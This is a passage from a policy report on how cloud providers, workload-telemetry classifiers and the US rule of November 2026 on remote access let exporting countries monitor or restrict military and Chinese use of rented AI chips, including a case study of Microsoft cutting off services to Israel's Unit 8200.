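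The provider still wouldn't know the customer's code, data or purpose. Heim and colleagues found that providers generally cannot, by design, keep or inspect a customer's code and data. Providers promise not to look without permission unless they need to do so to keep the system working or comply with the law. As with owned chips, the meters could show the same readings for work on military reports as for work on insurance claims.

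When the work is finished, the customer copies out the weights. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry all 140 gigabytes in under two minutes. A customer that froze the original weights and trained a small add-on would need to copy only the add-on. The provider's meters record the size of the transfer, but many customers move files that large for ordinary reasons.

The provider can close the account at any point. Heim and colleagues rated this "highly feasible" and noted that providers already do it widely. If the provider shut out the larger customer on the tenth day, the training run would stop. An exporter could not stop a run on chips it had sold.

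Even so, the customer might not lose ten days' work. The saved progress needed to resume this run would fill about 1,120 gigabytes, which the customer could copy out in 15 minutes. It could then continue with another provider, if it could find one with enough free chips. The provider would have much less time to intervene in the engineering firm's job, because it would have to become suspicious within 37 hours.

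### Using a model that the provider hosts

An organisation can also use a model hosted by a provider, without renting chips and programming them itself. It sends a question over the internet, and the provider's chips return an answer. The provider keeps the weights, so the customer can copy only the answers. If the provider closes the account, the customer immediately loses access to the model, though it may be able to train another on saved answers.

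The provider of a hosted model can also learn more about its use, because requests arrive as readable text or images unless the service has special protection. The provider can search requests for signs of military planning and refuse to answer those that show them. Recognising these signs requires judgement, since a question about the range of a howitzer could come from a staff officer or a history student.

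A cloud provider has the most control when it hosts the model itself, but only if an army cannot download that model's weights. Heim and colleagues left hosted models out of their main proposals, which covered customers who decide for themselves what the hardware does.

### The roles proposed in 2024

Heim and colleagues argued that cloud providers could help governments regulate AI in four ways:

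- **Security:** The provider protects models and data from thieves.
- **Record keeping:** It keeps track of who used how much computing, so that investigators can trace a model after an incident.
- **Verification:** It checks customers' identities and whether their work matches what they declared.
- **Enforcement:** It limits or ends access for customers who break the rules.

Control through cloud access has been described as more precise than a ban on chip exports, because a provider can cut off one customer and continue to serve the rest. The provider can also take milder steps, such as reducing a customer's share of the chips while it investigates.

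The proposal built on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which called for American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Its threshold was also too high to cover most military training. The 18-day run on 10,000 H200s would use a sixteenth of that many operations, and the engineering firm's job would use far fewer.

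Heim and colleagues focused their scheme on the largest models, partly to spare ordinary customers from surveillance. It is therefore a reasonable way to watch the leading AI developers but a poor way to find a small military project. They also warned that customers could move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopted similar rules.

### Telling training from other work

Verification depends on classifying a customer's work without reading it. Heim and colleagues doubted that the 95 per cent accuracy of early classifiers would hold in a commercial data centre, because researchers had mostly run the test programs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

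In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran the test against deliberate disguise that Ansari had found missing. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine types of Nvidia chip, including the H200. Once a second, they read nine measurements that the chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. These measurements contain none of the customer's data. Their classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate at telling whether a run was training.

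Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds devising ways to hide training and improving the classifier in response. They slowed the chips down, mixed training with inference, and made training resemble cryptocurrency mining. To test how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar trick, they left each of 20 families of tricks out of its training data in turn. It caught at least 90 per cent of the runs in 15 of the families. On the hardest cases, its accuracy was between 43 and 87 per cent.

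Training is hard to hide because the extra operations that change the weights use energy. The classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of training runs that used several chips, so it would probably detect the engineering firm's job on eight H200s.

That would help if the firm had told the provider it was rendering films. A mismatch between the declared work and the measurements would be a warning sign, and Heim and colleagues proposed that providers look for one. But the classifier wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of non-training work as training, so a provider with 10,000 non-training jobs a day could expect around 300 false alarms.

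A correct result is also less informative than it may seem. Training a model is legal and is one of the main reasons to rent an H200. If the engineering firm truthfully declared that it was training a language model, the classifier's result would match the declaration.

### Adding up each customer's computing

An audit of computing measures how much work a customer could have done. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies calculate this for each large customer and report it twice a year to BIS or an approved auditor:

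FLOP = peak speed × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

For the engineering firm's server, that is:

989 trillion × 0.4 × 133,200 × 8 ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁰

The provider's allocation logs show how many chips a customer had and for how long, and the provider checks the total chip-hours against its billing records. If it can't measure utilisation directly, it can assume a typical figure or estimate it from electricity use. The resulting estimate of total computing is an upper limit on the size of any one training run, because the customer may have divided the computing among several jobs.

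A customer could hide a large training run by splitting it among providers. If it trained for six days with each of three providers, carrying its saved progress from one to the next, each would record only a third of the total computing. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that providers share warning signs, as American banks do to detect fraud. Heim and colleagues recommended recording the rate of computing as well as the total, since a customer that rents 10,000 chips for six days stands out even if it then leaves.

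The audits would apply only above a threshold, to spare small customers. If BIS set it at 100,000 chip-hours a quarter, equal to about 46 chips running continuously, a customer could adapt a 70-billion-parameter model more than 300 times a quarter without reaching it. BIS could lower the threshold, but a single adaptation job would still be hard to find among the many other small rentals.

The method would work best for enforcing a quantity limit, such as a licence condition capping how much computing a foreign cloud company could supply to customers outside the United States.

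### What encryption hides

Cloud companies usually encrypt customers' files in storage and on the network. But an ordinary chip works on unencrypted data, so a person with full control of the server could in principle read it during the calculation.

Confidential computing closes most of this gap. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that it runs the customer's program in an isolated area of the processor, encrypts the memory and provides cryptographic proof of which code is running. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), this isolates the program from the cloud company's management software. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H200, support confidential computing.

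Hospitals, banks and AI developers worried about theft of their weights have good reasons to want this protection, but it would protect a military customer just as well. A court can order a provider to hand over a customer's data, but a provider without the key may have nothing readable to give. However, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that customers must still trust the provider to guard the hardware against physical attack.

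The same technology can remove much of the extra visibility gained by hosting a model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes services that hide the weights from the cloud company and the customer's requests from the model's owner. The owner could still run an automatic filter inside the protected area, but its staff couldn't read the requests that the filter let through.

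Encryption doesn't hide a chip's electricity use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single H200 from outside. They could tell training, inference and other computing apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models not in the classifier's training data. A provider that offers confidential computing therefore keeps most of the information it already used, and mainly gives up the option of reading the content in an emergency.

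Heim and colleagues hoped that confidential computing could eventually help regulators as well. A customer might prove, without revealing anything else, that it had not trained on a particular dataset. Such a proof can cover the code and the data but not the customer's plans for the finished model.

### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit

In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. This is the clearest public example of a provider withdrawing services from a military customer, but the case concerned surveillance and stored data, and nobody has reported that the unit was training a large model on the service.

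The case became public on 6 August 2025, when the Guardian published an investigation with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. It reported that Unit 8200 was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Three sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to help prepare airstrikes, according to CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review*.

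Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military only months earlier. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, studied documents and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. The company knew who its customer was, because its internal data linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, according to an Associated Press report described by SecurityWeek. But a subscription record shows only how much storage a customer uses, not whose phone calls are stored there.

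After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The investigators examined Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages, and did not open the ministry's files. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including records showing that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services.

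Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, credited the newspaper with helping the company, writing that some of the newspaper's sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft could have withdrawn the services at any time, but it needed outsiders to tell it what to look for.

Much of the data was apparently gone by the time Microsoft acted. Sources told the Guardian that the unit had stored as much as 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls in the Netherlands and moved them out of the country within days of the article. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* dates the transfer to early August, more than six weeks before the cutoff. The unit reportedly planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered CBS News' questions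 about this.

Israeli military officials told local media that the unit had backed up its data and that the cutoff had done no operational damage (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*). The officials had an obvious reason to play down the effect, but their account is plausible because the news article gave the unit plenty of warning. A trained model would have been much easier to save, since the weights of a 70-billion-weight model take up about 1/57,000 as much space as the unit's 8,000 terabytes of data.

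Microsoft could have made the data harder to move by freezing it on the day of the article. But that would have punished a customer on the basis of a newspaper report, before Microsoft had checked its own records. A bank or hospital might hesitate to use a cloud service that did this.

Public pressure also played a part. Employees and investors were objecting to Microsoft's military work, and protesters occupied Smith's office in late August, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). An engineering firm adapting a model for an army on one rented server would probably not attract reporters or protesters.

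Microsoft published its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in June 2026. The findings had not changed, and the company was still selling the ministry software, cloud services and AI services such as translation. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* criticised the review because nobody had examined the contents of the military data.

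Microsoft is strengthening its checks before it signs national-security contracts, and it has given employees a new way to report concerns, anonymously if they wish. It has not promised to read customers' data in future, but these measures could help it learn about misuse sooner without breaking its privacy promises. The reporting channel depends on an employee knowing what the customer is doing.

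### The customer's view of provider control

Israel had tried to protect itself against this kind of cutoff in 2021, when it signed the Project Nimbus contract with Google and Amazon. According to The Intercept (2024), the $1.2 billion deal gives the Israeli government, including its military, access to cloud computing and AI. It replaces Google's usual terms with "adjusted" ones that Google and the government drafted together.

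The Guardian later reported that the contract bars the companies from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. Israeli officials wanted this clause because they feared that employees or shareholders would press the companies to withdraw, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon agreed to stringent unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract*.

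According to the findings summarised in Democracy Now!'s *Google and Amazon Violated Their Own Terms of Service* (2025), the companies must also secretly notify Israel if a foreign court orders them to hand over its data. Both companies deny evading any legal obligations. If the reports are accurate, a provider can be technically able to shut out a military customer but have signed away the right to. Such a contract would probably be a weak defence against a direct order from the American government, whose laws bind both companies.

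These precautions are reasonable from the customer's side. A government that runs its defence on a foreign company's servers could lose access during a war if the company changes its policy or its own government orders it to cut off service. Berger described Microsoft's power as a "kill switch" and warned that security agencies may come to avoid private providers, especially foreign ones. China's regulator objected to the H20 over an unproven allegation that the chip could be shut down remotely, but there is no dispute that a cloud provider can shut out a customer who rents chips.

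The providers also work for their own country's armed forces, which gives foreign governments another reason for caution. Microsoft runs a separate service, Azure Government, for American agencies, and its website lists defence and intelligence among its markets. *Codename MDASH comes to Azure Government* (Phillips, 2026) announced an AI tool on that service that helps agencies find software flaws. Heim and colleagues noted that some providers hold classified government data.

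An American cloud company may therefore refuse a foreign army while it supplies the Pentagon. That suits an American official who wants to limit China's military, but it does little to reassure a third country that worries about military AI in general, or about American power over its own defence. Each cutoff also gives other armed forces a reason to buy their own chips, which they can use without a provider seeing or stopping what they do.

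### Sale and rental compared

| | Chips sold to the user | Chips rented to the user | Model hosted for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge before use | Declared buyer and purpose, number of chips | Declared customer, number of chips, hours booked | Declared customer and purpose |
| Knowledge during use | Almost none unless the owner cooperates | Logins, hours, electricity and network traffic, but usually not data, code or purpose | Amount of use, and the requests and answers unless encryption hides them |
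| Power to stop | Can refuse future chips, repairs and updates | Can close the account, unless the contract forbids it | Can close the account or refuse single requests, unless the contract forbids it |
| What survives a cutoff | The chips, the data and the weights | Data and weights that the user has copied out | Saved answers |

A customer that has copied out its trained weights keeps them, whether it bought or rented the chips. Rental therefore gives the most control over long training runs, because the provider has weeks to notice them and can stop them before the model is finished. It also gives some control over daily use. If 10,000 officers relied on a model running on 160 rented H200s, closing the account would interrupt their work until the army found other chips.

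A cloud provider has much less control over short jobs than over long ones. By the time an outsider reports that a firm has adapted a model for an army, the firm has probably copied the weights elsewhere and stopped renting the server.

### Four arrangements, from most control to least

The exporting country's control over rented chips depends on who runs the data centre and where it is. Its control is greatest when one of its own companies runs the chips at home. An American provider with a data centre in Virginia, for example, must obey American court orders, and investigators with a warrant can enter the building, question the staff and seize the records. Because the chips stay in the country, investigators don't have to trace smugglers across a border.

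If the same provider puts the chips in a data centre abroad, it can still close accounts from its headquarters. Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli customer that had used storage in the Netherlands. American law binds the company, but the host country's law also applies to the building and the staff. The host government could restrict the release of records or, in a serious dispute, seize the chips.

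American officials lose much more control when a foreign company owns the chips and rents them out in a third country, as Megaspeed did in Southeast Asia. That company may be able to meter use and close accounts as Microsoft can, but the officials depend on it to do so. They can threaten its supply of new chips, and since November 2026 they can require a licence for some of its customers. If it hides who those customers are, the officials know little more than they would after an ordinary sale.

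The exporting country has the least control when the user owns the chips, because the user doesn't need a provider to use them. A cloud company in the user's country may add very little control. Paratera, which won a contract to supply computing time to the Chinese military, can presumably measure its customer's use as well as any American provider could, but it has no evident reason to report that use to the US government or stop it.

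## Rented chips in third countries and the US rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually train a model on American chips it was not allowed to buy, as long as another company owned them and kept them outside China. This was possible because US rules controlled the movement of chips, and renting a chip doesn't move it. A new rule requires a licence when a foreign data centre supplies Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H200s provide. That limit makes it hard to rent enough chips to train a large language model, but an army needs only about a hundredth as many to adapt an existing one.

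### Why renting was not an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply when someone exports, reexports or transfers an item. In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a cloud service was not subject to these regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS likewise did not count it as an export when foreign customers used a program on an American server, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

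BIS wrote the first opinion more than thirteen years before it restricted AI chips. Suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent bought 1,000 H200s in 2025. The seller did not need a licence to ship to Malaysia. A Chinese developer could then log in from Hangzhou, upload its data, train a model and download the weights, while the chips stayed in Malaysia.

The weights did cross a border, but BIS was not enforcing any control on them. The AI Diffusion Rule had created a control category for some model weights, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule removed that category.

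South-East Asia became the centre of this business. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes American and Chinese technology companies coming to the region for land, electricity and new customers. Chinese companies dominate the region's market for rented AI computing, according to the economist Garcia Herrero in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026). The operator Speedmatrix reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese customers in a similar way.

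### What US law already covered

A Chinese company could not avoid the rules by buying chips through a foreign subsidiary, because the worldwide licence requirement of 2023 covers such subsidiaries. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that this requirement still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* explains that BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule did not change the requirement.

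Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, a Chinese company can get case-by-case review of a licence application for H200s at its data centre in Shanghai, but faces a presumption of denial for the same chips at its data centre in Singapore. Before November 2026, however, it could rent H200s from an independent operator in Singapore without a licence, because the controls depended more on who owned the chips than on who used them.

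An exception for military work already existed. In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS warned that suppliers might need a licence to send chips to a foreign cloud company if they knew it would use them to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of a customer headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The warning also applied to cloud companies that already had the chips and began using them for such training.

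The statement went further for American citizens and companies, who might need a licence to support such training in any way, even if no chip moved. This could apply directly to an American cloud provider. BIS set no minimum amount of computing, so renting out even a single server could require a licence.

In practice, the policy depends on the provider knowing what the model is for. The engineering firm in the earlier example could adapt a language model for a military client in 37 hours for about $600. The firm would have no reason to mention the client, and the provider would have little reason to ask. The term "military intelligence" also covers only the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of armed forces, so a model that plans fuel deliveries for a tank brigade might fall outside it.

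### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require a licence for the rental itself. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control under the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it is not one of the three chip bills that lawmakers reportedly included in the December text of the defence bill.

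The Act would make the most difference to chips inside the United States. If a Chinese company rents 5,000 chips in Virginia, nobody has exported them, so a rule based on exports appears not to apply. The November rule covers data centres "wherever located", but it requires a licence only when someone exports, reexports or transfers chips. The Act would let BIS control rentals in both Virginia and Johor, but BIS would have to write a rule to do so.

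### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

Without that power, the government tied its new rule to the movement of chips. The main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the person doing so has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Country Group D:5 or Macau, which in practice are mostly Chinese. BIS reviews applications case by case. Wiley concludes that the rule greatly narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without completely overturning it.

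The knowledge test applies at the time of the transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Unlike the policy statement of 2025, the rule does not depend on what the model is for. This makes it easier to apply, because public records usually show where a company is headquartered but not why it is training a model. A front company with well-hidden owners could still pass the check.

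**The threshold.** The requirement applies when the data centre supplies such companies with more than 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster's summary suggests that the limit applies to these customers' combined total. If so, a data centre that rented 40 H200s to each of 20 Chinese companies would exceed it.

The rule adds together data centres that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing 2,000 H200s among three connected buildings. A customer could still rent 700 H200s from each of three unconnected operators without any of them exceeding the limit. Slow links between the three clusters would make it hard to combine them for one training run, but the customer could use them for separate jobs.

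**Later changes of use.** Some operators will take on Chinese customers after their chips arrive. If this takes them over the threshold, it counts as a transfer, and the operator or owner must apply for a licence even if it had no part in the original export. The EAR often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption doesn't apply here, so the requirement also covers chips in foreign-made servers.

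Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. In that time, a Chinese developer already renting 10,000 H200s could train the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example four times.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the models that choose which products or videos to show a customer. BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption depends on how customers use the chips, which is again hard to check because a cloud provider usually can't see their code. A video company could rent 5,000 chips for recommendations and train a language model on them part of the time.

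Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. Stan (2026) describes these reports as monthly in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company in Johor would still need a licence to supply Chinese customers above the threshold.

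### What 12 million TPP can do

An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold works out to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

That is 95 servers of eight chips each. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting them all would cost about $1.1 million a month. Garcia Herrero calls the threshold low and writes that it covers almost any AI data centre.

If the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed for 30 days, they can perform:

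760 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP

| Job | FLOP | Time on 760 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Training an image model that recognises targets | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 10 minutes |
| Adapting a 70-billion-weight model with 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 23 minutes |
| Training a 7-billion-weight model on 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | 1.6 days |
| Training a 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

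The two shortest times are again only theoretical. One server could adapt the 70-billion-weight model in a day and a half, using about 1 per cent of the permitted computing. A customer running such jobs one after another on each of the 95 servers could finish about 1,850 in a month.

The threshold limits how much computing power a data centre supplies at once, but not for how long. A Chinese developer could therefore rent 750 H200s for a little over eight months and train the 70-billion-weight model without the provider needing a licence under section 744.24. The delay would hurt a commercial developer, because competitors would release better models in the meantime, but it might matter less to an army that wanted its own model and had nowhere else to train it.

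Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them would reach it. The limit on computing stays roughly the same as chips improve, which is an advantage over a rule that counts chips.

BIS wants to restrict computing large enough to train or run advanced models, but the threshold restricts training much more effectively than running them. In the earlier example, 10,000 officers could use a 70-billion-weight model every day with about 160 H200s, roughly a fifth of the limit. An army could rent that many without its provider needing a licence under this provision, unless other Chinese customers had already used most of the data centre's allowance.

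The rule can therefore make it much harder for Chinese companies to train leading models on rented chips abroad. Since China's armed forces adopt civilian models, this may eventually leave them with weaker ones. The rule can't do much to stop a military contractor from training a target recogniser or adapting an open-weight model, because both jobs are far too small. For those, the United States still relies on the 2025 policy, which applies only if the provider knows what its customer is doing.

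### Enforcement through the supply of new chips

BIS's main threat is to withhold the chips that an operator wants to buy next, because the agency can't switch off a server in Johor or enter the building without Malaysia's consent. The rule makes this threat explicit: operators that continue existing services without a licence after the 90 days will "face future export restrictions".

This threat should work well on a cloud company that plans to keep growing, because its customers will expect each new generation of chips. It is weaker against an operator that has finished building and has one large Chinese tenant on a long contract, because the operator might decide that the tenant's rent is worth more than its next order from Nvidia. The penalty may also come too late, since the customer keeps any weights it has already downloaded.

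The United States can put pressure on the host country as well. BIS says it will consider import restrictions, stricter chip licence rules and a lower export control status for a country whose government tolerates evasion. It can also put the companies involved on the Entity List.

Malaysia has already advised data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies blacklisted by the United States, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The advice is not a ban, and it covers only those seven companies, while the November rule applies to Chinese customers whether or not they are on a blacklist.

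### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS had only 25 enforcement officials abroad in July 2026. It now has to process licences for five more countries and watch for Chinese customers in data centres worldwide, under a rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote. In Stan's article, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

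The main reply is that exporters and operators must do much of the checking themselves. They have a strong reason to do it, since they could lose their supply of chips if they make a mistake. Clusters above the threshold are also fairly easy to notice. Ninety-five H200 servers and their cooling might draw 1.4 megawatts, and the operator needs contracts for the building and electricity, as well as contracts with customers. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can help confirm that the chips are there, but not who is renting them.

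This reply is convincing when a well-known Chinese company rents thousands of chips under its own name, but less so when the renter is a new company in Singapore with hidden owners. Someone has to trace those owners, and the operator may prefer not to investigate them closely.

### The dispute over past deals

Lawyers also disagree with the government about what was legal before November. The rule makes assertions about earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access, and the law firm Morrison Foerster calls those assertions "contestable". A company that followed BIS's published opinions could still face an investigation if the government now believes its project needed a licence.

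One possible source of the disagreement is the difference between exporting chips "for" a company and exporting them "to" it. BIS describes the new control as a "logical extension" of the old ones, which it says already required a licence to export chips "for" companies headquartered in China. Greenberg Traurig, describing the guidance of May 2026, writes of exports "to" such companies. A Malaysian operator that filled a building with chips for a single Chinese tenant would have exported nothing to the tenant, but it would arguably have bought the chips for the tenant.

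The government's case would be strongest if the tenant had chosen the chips, paid for them in advance and had sole use of them, because the arrangement would then be close to a purchase, even if it was called a rental. The case would be weakest against an ordinary cloud company with hundreds of customers, which could cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014. The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027.

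### Lost business in South-East Asia

The host countries' main complaint is economic. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the rule threatens projects that depend on Chinese demand, and that investors and lenders are reassessing the sector. Garcia Herrero expects the financiers of these data centres to be among the losers.

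Operators could look for other customers. In Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (2026), the chief executive of the price-tracking company Liquid Compute said that some Asian data centres with spare capacity are already "trying to broker it into the US". The five-country licence requirement also favours data centres owned by American companies, because they can still receive chips there without that licence. The data centres may stay full, but that doesn't compensate a Malaysian company that loses its main tenant to an American competitor.

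Rental prices suggest the loss so far is modest. According to Liquid Compute's index, the price of renting a B300 fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. The government published the rule on 16 November, so part of the fall may have come before it. Existing customers could also stay until February. A better test will come after that deadline, when operators without a licence have to choose between keeping their Chinese tenants and receiving their next shipment of chips.

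### First effects on Chinese developers

The Chinese AI laboratory Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, had hoped to finish training its next main model, GLM-5.5, and release it by the end of 2026. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said the new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.AI's competitor Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

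GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion weights, but models of this size often use only a small part of their weights for each token. If it uses 100 billion per token and Z.AI trains it on 30 trillion tokens, the run would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 23 months on the 760 H200s that a data centre can supply without a licence. A developer competing with American companies could not wait that long, so it would need a licensed provider or chips in China.

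The delays have other causes besides the November rule. Z.AI was already behind schedule, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. Moonshot's forecast is for a complete loss of overseas computing, but BIS may grant some licences. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is therefore premature, at least about the rule.

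Developers can also adapt by designing more efficient models. On 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. If so, better methods could make up for part of the lost computing, although a developer with both better methods and more chips would still be ahead.

Chinese companies that can no longer rent chips abroad have more reason to press Beijing to release the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. If Beijing did, American officials would not have the control over those chips that they have over rented ones through foreign providers.
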